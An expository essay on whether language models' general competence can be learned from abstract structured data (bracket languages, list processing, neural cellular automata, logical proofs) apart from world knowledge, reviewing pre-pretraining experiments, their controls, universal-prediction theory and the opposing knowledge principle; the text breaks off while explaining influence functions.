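# Separating general competence from world knowledge in the pretraining of language models

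## What pretraining data teaches and how transfer is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the network predicts each token in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

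Almost anything in a text can help a network predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin show this with sentences whose last word is missing. A network that can complete "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that can name Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact. If "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the corpus, the network also learns to treat professors as men.

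The Woolf example is world knowledge: facts and domain know-how that a model can give without finding them in its prompt. General competence means abilities that work on many subjects. Suppose someone pastes in a list of thirty invented names with phone extensions and asks for one of them. No corpus contains the answer, and a model that returns the right extension does so by finding and copying earlier material. A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves. If there are two boxes in a room and someone asks for "the box", most people will ask which one. Language models, Jurafsky and Martin report, tend to skip the question and make an assumption. Nothing about boxes is missing from such a model. (Pretraining is also not the only source of dispositions, since developers afterwards train models to follow instructions and to match human preferences.)

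### Loss, perplexity and the parts of a transformer

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, averaged over text held out from training. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/64 gives 6. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens.

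Differences look bigger in perplexity than in loss. At an average loss of 3.3 in natural-logarithm units, cutting the loss by 0.6% cuts perplexity by about 2%. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) report bits per byte of text instead, and warn against comparing differences in that measure directly with the perplexity figures of earlier work.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins with its embeddings, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector, or list of numbers. Each attention layer has several heads, which can move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feedforward layers) process one position at a time (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). Finally, an output layer turns the resulting vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

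The embeddings and the output layer have separate weights for each token, while the attention and MLP layers between them, called the transformer body, use the same weights for all tokens. Many researchers think the MLP layers store a model's facts, and *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in support of this view.

### The renaming test

Replacing every symbol in a text with another, always using the same replacement for the same original, removes its content, which is what the text says about the world. It preserves the text's structure, which is its patterns of nesting, repetition and dependence between distant parts. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes a row of arbitrary signs that doesn't refer to any city or country, but a reader can still see if the same sentence appears again three pages later.

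*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) builds this test into a model. The model must give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", because a consistent swap of letters turns one into the other. Its parameters therefore cannot attach meaning to a particular letter or word. This is a severe handicap at the start of a text, where the model's perplexity exceeds an ordinary model's by about nine times the ordinary model's own perplexity. After 512 tokens of context, the gap is smaller than the ordinary model's perplexity. By then the model can partly work out the substitution, much as a codebreaker does from the statistics of English. So a renaming hides content less well as the text gets longer, at least from a reader that already has those statistics.

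The scope of each renaming also matters. If the same substitution covers the whole corpus, a network can still learn that symbol 812 goes with symbols 40 and 7, and anyone with the codebook could translate this back into a fact about France. The strict version of the test uses a new substitution for every document, so that no association between particular symbols carries over from one document to the next.

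Some kinds of data combine structure and content. A computer program runs the same after its variables are consistently renamed, but Stern and colleagues point out that comments and variable names, such as "tax_rate", carry the semantics of natural language. Jiang and colleagues accordingly treat undocumented Java code and documented code as two different domains. A mathematical proof still works after renaming if it states all its axioms and definitions. If it relies on a famous theorem by name, renaming breaks at least part of it, because the reader has to supply the theorem.

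Grammar is also hard to classify as either general competence or world knowledge. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) replaced each word of an English corpus with its part of speech, so that "the dog slept" becomes "determiner, noun, verb". This removes the words themselves, but the order of the tags still shows that English puts articles before nouns, which is a pattern in the data and could also be called a fact about English.

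### A worked example with brackets

The distinction is exact in a nested bracket language, where every closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. With 64 bracket types, the vocabulary has 128 tokens. Suppose a generator opens or closes a bracket with equal probability at each step, and picks the type of each new opening bracket uniformly at random.

After the string ( [ { the only legal closing bracket is }. A model that ignores the earlier brackets has to spread its probability over all 64 types of closing bracket, so its loss on the type of each one is log₂(64) = 6 bits. If a model keeps track of the open brackets, it can give the right type a probability of 1, which reduces this loss to zero.

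The totals follow from this. Every token costs 1 bit for the coin toss, and every opening bracket costs a further 6 bits for its type, which no model can foresee. Half of the tokens are opening brackets. Without tracking, each token costs 1 + 6 = 7 bits, a perplexity of 2⁷ = 128, which is no better than a blind guess over the whole vocabulary. With tracking, the average is 1 + 3 = 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. (This ignores the moments when no bracket is open and the generator has no choice but to open one.)

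Knowing facts about the world would not lower either number. The only thing to memorise is which closing bracket matches each opening one. The rest is the ability to remember which brackets are still open and retrieve the right one. English requires a similar ability. In "the keys that the man left on the roof are wet", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words earlier.

Experiments often use a shuffled variant, in which brackets of different types may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. Tracking the open brackets is then less help in predicting the next closing bracket. If three types are open and equally likely to close next, the type of that bracket has an entropy of log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, instead of zero. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that when two round brackets are open, nothing in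 the string marks which of them a closing bracket matches.

### The standard experiment

To find out whether practice on such strings helps with real language, researchers put a short extra phase before pretraining. The usual name for it, "pre-pretraining", comes from Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. The procedure is much the same from study to study:

1. A program generates abstract data, meaning sequences that state no facts about the world. They may be bracket strings, lists followed by their sorted versions, or successive states of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by one rule).
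2. A network with random parameters trains on this data by next-token prediction. The phase is short. Yamaguchi and colleagues run it for 500 steps, against 10,000 steps or more on text.
3. Where the two vocabularies differ, the researchers throw away the embeddings and the output layer and put in fresh random ones. They usually restart the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, as well.
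4. The network trains on natural text.
5. The researchers compare it with a baseline, a network of the same design that skipped the abstract phase and started on the text with random parameters. The yardstick is loss on held-out text, often together with tests of grammar, retrieval or reasoning.

The reset in step 3 removes everything that belonged to the abstract symbols, including the table of bracket pairs, so any remaining gain must lie in the transformer body, as Fittschen and colleagues argue. They go further than most and train a separate tokenizer for each phase, so even a network that starts on English has to relearn its vocabulary when it moves on to more English.

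Some studies don't need a reset. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, write an abstract task in the language model's own vocabulary, so they can carry every parameter over. This is simpler, but a gain could then come partly from the embeddings.

A gain in these experiments shows that structure alone can teach something useful for language. But none of the experiments produces a model that is competent and ignorant of the world, because by the end both networks have read a large amount of natural text and learned facts from it.

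### Controls

A gain over the baseline could have dull explanations, and the controls try to exclude them one at a time.

To test whether the benefit of abstract pretraining comes only from token frequencies, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their abstract sequences, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. On small algorithmic tasks such as sorting and retrieval, accuracy fell back to the baseline's. Shinnick and colleagues use a finer control that changes a single rule. In their task, a model reads a series of operations on a memory (put in A, put in B, remove one item, put in C) and then lists what is left. If the memory is a stack, the removal takes the newest item and leaves A and C. If it is a queue, the removal takes the oldest and leaves B and C. The inputs are identical, yet after the same text pretraining, the model trained on the queue version did worse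 on question answering than a model with no abstract phase, though loss on the text was similar.

Another possibility is that any extra training would help. To test this, researchers use a control whose first phase is natural text that the main phase does not use. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this first phase for the same 500 steps, and average benchmark scores stayed within about 0.4 points of the baseline at each of three model sizes. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer between two phases of natural text made the final loss worse, so they trained the control on one uninterrupted schedule. Earlier studies had reset the optimizer, which may have put natural text at a disadvantage in the comparison.

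The abstract phase might also help only by bringing the parameters to a convenient size, which would speed up any later training. To test this, researchers shuffle the values inside each layer or block of parameters after the abstract phase, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, accuracy dropped sharply. Shinnick and colleagues tried both shuffled parameters and random ones with matching mean and variance, on a task that requires following a chain of links. Both did somewhat better than an ordinary random start, but neither came near the results of the intact network. The size of the parameters therefore explains part of the gain but not most of it. These tests are weaker evidence about language itself, however, because they went straight from abstract data to small artificial tasks, with no natural text in between.

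### Additive and compute-matched comparisons

A study also has to decide how to account for the computation used in the abstract phase. In an additive comparison, both networks train on the same amount of natural text, and one also trains on abstract data. In a compute-matched comparison, both networks use the same total computation, so training on abstract data leaves less for text. Stern and colleagues write the total as C and the abstract share as α, so the network uses αC on abstract data and (1 − α)C on text. If C is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and α is 0.05, abstract data gets 5 × 10¹⁶ operations and text gets 9.5 × 10¹⁷. If text is scarce, the baseline uses its extra 5 × 10¹⁶ operations to train on the same text again.

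Researchers can also report results in a way that falls between the two. They cut the amount of text until the network with the abstract phase only just matches the baseline, then report the saving. In an example with invented numbers from Hu and colleagues, 500 abstract steps and 6,000 text steps reach the loss that otherwise takes 10,000 text steps, so the saving is 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35%.

An engineer allocating a compute budget needs the compute-matched comparison, but the additive comparison is more informative about where competence comes from. If adding abstract data to a fixed amount of text improves a model, the model learned something from sequences without content that it had not learned from that amount of text. If abstract data does worse than text in the compute-matched comparison, text was the better use of compute, but text contains both structure and content, and the result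 does not show which of the two the model learned from.

### What a separation would make possible

Jiang and colleagues present their work as a step towards disentangling the acquisition of knowledge from reasoning. Two practical hopes hang on that.

One possible benefit of separating competence from knowledge is a capable model without dangerous knowledge. If general competence came mostly from structure, developers could build it on harmless data and then choose which facts to add, leaving out, for example, methods for making a pathogen more transmissible. The existing approach is data filtering, which removes chosen documents or tokens from the corpus but can also remove useful abilities. Jurafsky and Martin cite the finding that models trained on text without toxic passages were somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

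The other hope is that models will learn fewer bad dispositions from their training data. Bracket strings contain no flattery, prejudice or deceit for a network to learn to continue. A model that got most of its competence from such data might need much less human writing, and developers could select that smaller amount with more care. How much less it would need depends on how far structure can replace content, and researchers disagree about that.

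## The case that competence comes from structure

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that text is such good training data because of its underlying structure, and that its meaning matters much less. People reason, give instructions and explain procedures in writing, which leaves patterns in the text. On this view, a network that predicts the text well has to carry out something like the same steps. The subject matter is then incidental, and other data with equally rich patterns should train the same abilities.

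Abstract data with cleaner patterns might even train language models better than ordinary text does. In ordinary text, a network can often guess the next word by knowing which words usually occur together, without following the reasoning. Text also contains human biases and mixes facts with reasoning. Its supply is finite, and Lee and colleagues cite a forecast that it will be nearly exhausted by 2028. A program can generate abstract data in any quantity.

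If this view is right, a network that has practised on meaningless sequences should find human language easier to learn.

### Music, code and brackets before Spanish

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) tested this with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained each LSTM on one kind of data, froze it, and then trained only new word embeddings on Spanish. Only the frozen part relates words to one another, so the network had to process Spanish sentences using what it had learned from the original data.

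The music was 172 hours of classical piano, encoded with a vocabulary of 310 tokens. The computer code was Java with the comments removed. The bracket corpora used integers as brackets, and the second appearance of a number closed the first. In the nested corpus, pairs never crossed. In the flat corpus, a program drew numbers with the frequencies of Spanish words and wrote each one twice, separated by a distance typical of grammatically linked words in Spanish. The control corpus had the same frequencies but no pairs.

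| Data before Spanish | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens with Spanish word frequencies | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested pairs | 171 | 47% |
| Flat pairs | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| Turkish | 118 | 64% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

The last column converts perplexity to bits of loss and sets the network trained on Spanish itself at 100%. Writing every random token twice closed almost half the gap. Nesting the pairs added nothing, which surprised Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, because many linguists regard recursion as the core of human language. They concluded that an LSTM gains about as much from looking back at one relevant earlier token as from recursion.

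Still, all twelve human languages in the study did better than any of the other data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky attribute this to syntax that the languages share. The human-language corpora all came from Wikipedia, so similar subject matter may also have helped.

A second trial of music, *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), reports transfer to language in models with attention layers and explains it by listing parallels between the two. Notes form phrases and sections much as words form clauses and paragraphs, and a theme that returns after a long development resembles a verb that agrees with a distant subject. These parallels are plausible, but listing them does not show which one matters.

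The finding about nesting depends on whether the two members of a pair are the same token. In *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) gave each pair two different tokens, because linked words in real sentences are usually different words, such as "I" and "am". A small transformer pretrained on nested pairs then reached a perplexity of 160.6 on English sentences, compared with 175.7 for flat pairs. When both members of a pair were the same token, flat pairs did better, with a perplexity of 191.9 compared with 212.4 for nested pairs.

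Ri and Tsuruoka also found that networks trained on tokens drawn independently of each other did worse than frozen networks with random parameters, especially when the networks were LSTMs. Nothing in such data depends on context, so the networks had learned to discard it, and simple classifiers could recover less of the earlier input from their output. But training on an artificial language with even a very loose dependence between tokens beat random parameters. Each sentence in this language had a random "topic" that made certain tokens more likely, in no particular order. Ri and Tsuruoka tentatively concluded that the networks learn to characterise a token by its neighbours at specific positions, which is useful in any language.

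### From perplexity to tasks

Perplexity on Spanish or English is only a loose measure of competence. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore used six tasks from GLUE, a set of English tests such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They trained a transformer with 41 million parameters to fill in missing tokens in abstract sequences, then trained the whole network on each task.

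Without any pretraining, the average score was 61.6. Pretraining on flat pairs raised it by 14.5 points, about as much as pretraining on text in Kannada, a language of southwestern India (14.7 points). English text raised it by 20.5. The distance between the two members of each pair mattered, since flat pairs raised the score by only 7.2 points when the members were always adjacent.

The effects differ between tasks in a way the average doesn't show. Judging whether a film review is positive depends on knowing what English words mean. On that task, English pretraining added 4.3 points, while flat pairs lowered the score by 1.1 and Kannada raised it by only 0.3. Pairs helped most with rating how similar two sentences are, where finding matching words helps a lot.

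Chiang and Lee then tested whether the models relied only on matching words. One GLUE task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. They replaced the sentence with a copy of the question, so the right answer was always no. The model pretrained on English got 64.8% right, and the model pretrained on nested pairs got 1.0%. A model without pretraining got 0.1%, so pretraining on nested pairs did not cause the weakness, but it barely reduced it.

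### From language to images and proteins

If training on language builds general machinery, that machinery should also work on other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained only new input and output layers and some small position and scaling parameters, which together made up less than 0.1% of the total. They tested the model on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, classifying images cut into patches, and predicting how proteins fold.

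The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. On handwritten digits, for example, it scored 98.0%, compared with 99.1% for the fully trained network. It scored 12.7% on a protein task with 1,195 possible answers, where the fully trained network scored 9%.

Much of this performance comes from the transformer design, since Lu and colleagues found that a frozen network with random parameters reached 91.7% accuracy on digits and 9.3% on proteins. They also tested a network pretrained on an abstract task, recalling bit strings. It scored 97.8% on digits, nearly equal to the language model. On small colour photographs it scored 62.6%, compared with 68.2% for the language model and 61.7% for the random network, and on proteins it did worse than the random network. Pretraining on the abstract task therefore gave part of the benefit of pretraining on language, and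 the benefit of language pretraining extended to data with no words.

### Which bracket languages help

Most of these early networks stayed frozen after their first phase. Hu and colleagues kept training every parameter, as in ordinary pretraining, and asked why some abstract languages help more than others. They proposed that the language should have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer strings than it has seen.

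For the second condition they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language. If a C-RASP program can define a language, some transformer can recognise that language. These programs work largely by counting. With one type of bracket, a program checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point and that the totals are equal at the end. If brackets of different types may cross, it keeps a separate count for each type. C-RASP cannot check strict nesting with several types, because each closing bracket has to match the type of a particular opening bracket, and C-RASP cannot compare two positions in the string.

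Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters first on one of four abstract languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets gave the lowest loss, with a first phase of 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens. Nested brackets of many types came second and needed about 1,000 steps. Both beat a first phase of additional web text. A language in which each random string is followed by a copy of itself did not help, no matter how long the first phase lasted, and random strings alone made the final loss worse.

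The ranking only partly fits the two conditions. Nested brackets of many types can't be expressed in C-RASP, but they did better than brackets of a single type, which meet both conditions.

To test whether simple statistics could explain the benefit, Hu and colleagues generated sequences with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as the crossing brackets, but without the rule. All of these did worse than the real brackets. The models were also tested on grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain", which is grammatical, and "Even Bill would ever complain", which is not. The score is how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. All four abstract languages improved the average score, though not every part of the test, while additional web text did not improve the average.

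A one-billion-parameter model trained only on text used 1.63 billion tokens. A model of the same size that trained on brackets first reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. But a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 20 billion for a model this size, so the experiment covers less than a tenth of a normal training run.

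### Sorting lists and deriving theorems

Jiang and colleagues used data that did not resemble grammar. Their most useful data for text and code consisted of short lists followed by a processed version: the list sorted, the list without its duplicates, or two lists merged into one without duplicates. About two million tokens of this data were enough for a clear improvement, equal to 0.3% of the web text in their main experiment, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics exercises.

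They also measured how much ordinary data the lists could replace. Models trained on the lists matched the baseline's loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. A small code model trained with the abstract phase also solved some of a set of Python problems, while the same model without that phase solved none in up to 80 attempts at each.

Their most striking result comes from a much smaller experiment. A model is given 30 pairs of markers and values, then one of the markers again, and has to return its value. This is similar to finding one person's phone extension in a pasted list of invented names. After training on nested brackets, accuracy rose from 10% to 98%. But the network had only two layers and was never trained on natural text.

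The most useful kind of practice differed from skill to skill. Practice on successive states of a simple cellular automaton raised accuracy on adding numbers with reversed digits from 76% to 91%, whereas practice on removing duplicates lowered it to 45%. If competence comes from structure, it seems to come from many structures that train different skills.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) argue that brackets and lists are too simple to prepare a model for language, and use logical proofs instead. Their generator has 247 patterns of inference and works backwards from a goal. To derive "Q or P", it can use the premises "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". It then looks for ways to derive each of those premises, and repeats the process. The model is given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and must produce the next step. The generator also adds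 copies of each proof with the symbols renamed, so the model cannot rely on particular letters.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of such data, then on roughly 100 billion tokens of text, much more than in most earlier studies. They trained other models on the same amount of brackets or list processing first.

| First phase | Final perplexity | Average on 17 basic tasks |
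| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| List processing | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical proofs | 11.074 | 87.4% |

Perplexity improved by only about 1% with either brackets or proofs. The models differed far more on the tasks, which include manipulating strings, forming words and reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues report that the model with proofs reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. It also withstood compression better, and still matched the full baseline's accuracy after about a third of its weights were removed.

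These results are tentative because each comes from a single training run. The baseline must have reached 80% for the comparison but finished at 77.3%, so the averages apparently fluctuate between checkpoints. The selection of tasks also favours the method, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with an abstract phase had reached 80%, which would have excluded any task that only the baseline had mastered.

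### Neural cellular automata

Brackets, lists and proofs all follow rules that a person chose. Lee and colleagues wanted a source with a practically unlimited supply of different rules, and a way to control how complex they are. The rule of a cellular automaton sets each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours' states. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, the rule is fixed. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network is the rule. The procedure for one training sequence is:

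1. Fill a 12 × 12 grid at random, giving each cell one of ten states. The edges wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.
2. Create a tiny network with random weights. It takes the states of a cell and its neighbours and outputs the cell's next state, with a trace of randomness. Nobody trains this network, and every sequence gets a new one.
3. Apply the network to all the cells at once, over and over, and record each grid.
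4. Compress the record with gzip, a standard file compressor. Keep it only if the compressed file is more than half the size of the original. This removes rules that soon lead to a frozen or repetitive grid.
5. Cut each grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells. Four cells with ten states each allow 10⁴ patterns, so the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens.
6. Write out the patches row by row, with a marker before and after each grid, up to 2,048 tokens. This is enough for 53 complete grids.

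A transformer then learns to predict the next token. The first grid is random, so no model can average a loss below log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, per patch on it. From the second grid on, the next state of a patch depends on the patch itself and the ring of cells around it, which lie in nine patches of the previous grid. The model has to attend to those patches, about 38 tokens back, and infer from earlier changes how the rule applies to them.

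Memorising a rule is of little use, because the next sequence has a different one. The main experiments used 164 million tokens, covering at least 80,000 rules. The procedure for finding the rule does carry over from one sequence to the next, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why the training helps with language. A reader of a story or a program also has to use the beginning to work out what governs the rest.

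They tested the idea on models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. On web text, mathematics and code, perplexity after ordinary pretraining was usually 4–6% lower than without the automata, and models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. On one corpus of educational web pages, the improvement grew from 4% to 6% as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters. The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, so the gain lasts beyond the start of training.

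The automata also beat text as a first phase of training, even when the text had a large advantage. Lee and colleagues trained one model on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and let it keep its embeddings. The model trained on a tenth as many tokens of automata still ended with about 5% lower perplexity. They suggest two reasons: early in training, a network mostly learns shallow, local patterns from text, and text is repetitive, whereas every automaton is a new function.

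Gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The difference on one programming test was not statistically significant. On another, with 32 attempts, the model with automata did 4.55% better than the baseline.

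The best evidence that structure matters comes from varying the gzip filter. Code benefited most from automata that compressed to 30–40% of their size, and web text from those above 50%. The corpora differ in the same direction, since the code compressed to about 32% of its size and the web text to 60–70%. If the automata only put the parameters into a convenient range, there would be no obvious reason for the best setting to follow the complexity of the later data.

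### The argument from universal prediction

It may still seem odd that random automata should help with English. A general explanation comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from 1964. The method considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more. The weight of a string x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

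M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next symbol is a is then M(xa)/M(x).

A simplified version shows why this works so well. Suppose an N-bit program produces a stream of data, and a predictor always makes the prediction backed by most of the remaining weight. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly, which hold at least half of that weight, so after k mistakes at most 2^(−k) of the weight is left. The true program has weight 2^(−N) and is never eliminated, so the predictor can make at most N mistakes, however long the stream is.

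No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, since there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) propose training a network to approximate it. They feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and use its output as training data. Each program of N bits has a probability of 2^(−N) of being drawn, which is the weight Solomonoff's method gives it. With unlimited data and capacity and a perfect training algorithm, the network would converge on Solomonoff's predictions.

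Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the programs' length, running time and output. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on this data transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. This supports the idea that they had learned reusable patterns, though the tasks used artificial sequences rather than language.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) connects the theory to pretraining. Bloem argues that a model can learn from random noise that has been processed by a computer, even though computation cannot add information to it, because structure is what makes data valuable for learning. Pure noise has the most information but the least value. Random input to a computer is much more likely to produce structured text than random typing is. A monkey at a typewriter would have to hit every letter of Shakespeare by luck, while a monkey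 at a computer would only have to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is shorter because the text has regularities.

Bloem passes random characters through neural networks with random weights, sometimes repeatedly, and trains a transformer on the result. Some patterns the transformer learns are specific to one sample, such as which characters are common, and these average out across samples. Other patterns hold in almost every sample. For example, a character that is common at the start of a string will probably be common at the end. Bloem describes what such data teaches as general computational structure, as opposed to world knowledge.

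Suppose the training data comes from a mixture of sources, and source c has the share p(c). The mixture gives any string at least p(c) times the probability that c gives it. A model that predicts the mixture perfectly therefore loses at most log₂(1/p(c)) bits in total on a string from c, compared with a perfect model of c alone. If the share is 1/1,024, the extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the string is.

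By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Bloem accepts this but assumes real data comes from some computational process with random input, which excludes most of those tasks. The trained transformers predicted six simple datasets better than chance without having seen them, and larger models did better. They also beat a simple statistical model fitted to the preceding characters on some of the datasets, but not all.

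Philosophers of science are more reserved about the ideal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that no learning method is universal in the full sense. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation to Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties. The guarantee for a limited mixture still holds, but its strength depends on how much weight the mixture gives to sources like human writing. Nobody knows that weight for random networks or automata, and if it is tiny, the added loss in bits could be enormous.

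The theory also doesn't remove the need to learn facts from text. Any program that generates the text of an encyclopedia has to contain the encyclopedia's facts, which makes the program long, and the limit on the predictor's mistakes grows with the program's length. A perfect universal predictor that had never read about France would still need text to learn the name of the French capital, though it would need less text than other learners to work out the patterns around the name.

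### The cognitive core

In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the best-known goal for this line of thought, a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. In Karpathy's example, the model could not give the date William the Conqueror's reign ended from memory, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look up the date. In an interview that October, Karpathy suggested that even a billion parameters might be enough, and that today's models rely too heavily on memorised knowledge. Even a cognitive core would need some world knowledge, since it has to recognise a name to work out what to look up.

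*General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, a 2025 position paper by Seungwook Han and colleagues, argues that language models reason poorly in unfamiliar settings because they learn reasoning and knowledge together. It cites as evidence the models' trouble with simple algorithms in obscure programming languages. It proposes training reasoning first, by trial and error on synthetic tasks, and keeping knowledge in a separate memory that the model can search.

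Han and a co-author, Pulkit Agrawal, also worked on the automata. Lee and colleagues describe their experiments as an early prototype of a larger plan to pretrain a model entirely on clean synthetic data and then teach it word meanings from a small, curated body of text.

The experiments are still far from this. In the largest one, automata made up about 0.2% of the tokens, and text made up the rest. Adding more abstract data isn't enough to get there. Hu and colleagues found that training on brackets for too many steps made the later loss on text worse. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit of automata with ten or fifteen states peaked at a moderate number of tokens, though the benefit of two-state automata kept growing over the range they tested. They regard the design of better generators as the main open problem.

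## The case that competence depends on content

On the opposing view, better generators won't help much, because most of what people call reasoning is a store of methods, each learned from particular cases. When a customer's car won't start, a mechanic asks whether the headlights come on. If they do, the battery probably isn't flat, and the mechanic moves on to the starter motor. Each step in this reasoning depends on something the mechanic knows about cars, and the order of the questions comes from having repaired a lot of them. Without this knowledge, the mechanic could still get from an "if" to a "then", but that wouldn't be enough to find the fault.

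### Chemists and chess masters

In the 1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and others at Stanford began work on Dendral, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. Most of their colleagues in AI were then putting their hopes in better general procedures for reasoning. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes how Dendral handled the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. The limits of three-dimensional space allow almost 43 million arrangements of these atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced this to 14.7 million, and rules of thumb for reading mass spectra reduced it to 1.3 million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance left a single candidate, so the quality of the program's search method no longer mattered.

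Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the knowledge principle from such cases. It states that a system is highly competent "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They argued that only a small part of this knowledge generalises to other fields without losing most of its power. They also saw no need for a new kind of reasoning engine, because strategies such as induction and analogy are themselves pieces of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* similarly suggests that very intelligent people may owe their ability less to superior general methods than to how they organise what they know.

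However, the principle counts methods as knowledge, which weakens the case that competence depends on content. A network that has learned to match brackets has acquired a method, and therefore knowledge in this sense, without any content. The dispute is therefore about how specific the useful methods are.

Studies of chess players offer some evidence that competence depends on content. The psychologist de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, perhaps fewer, but are much better at picking the right ones. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated de Groot's memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it on an empty board. On middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces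 were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees a position as a handful of familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A common estimate is that masters know some 50,000 of them. (The advantage on random boards does not vanish entirely. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis that found a slight one, apparently because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.)

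This supports the idea that skill consists of many particular patterns. It doesn't show that the patterns have to come from meaningful material, because chess is itself abstract. Renaming every knight a "horse" would leave each attack and defence unchanged. The result is still a difficulty for the view that competence can be learned from abstract structure, since a master's patterns hardly help even with a scrambled chessboard, and English is much further from chess than that. However, the gains on English after training on brackets suggest that networks carry more over than the chess master did.

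### Tracing answers to training documents

For language models, researchers can study more directly which cases a skill came from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced two models' answers to individual pretraining documents.

The direct way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from a model that is already trained:

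1. Compute how the loss on the document changes with each parameter. This gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters.
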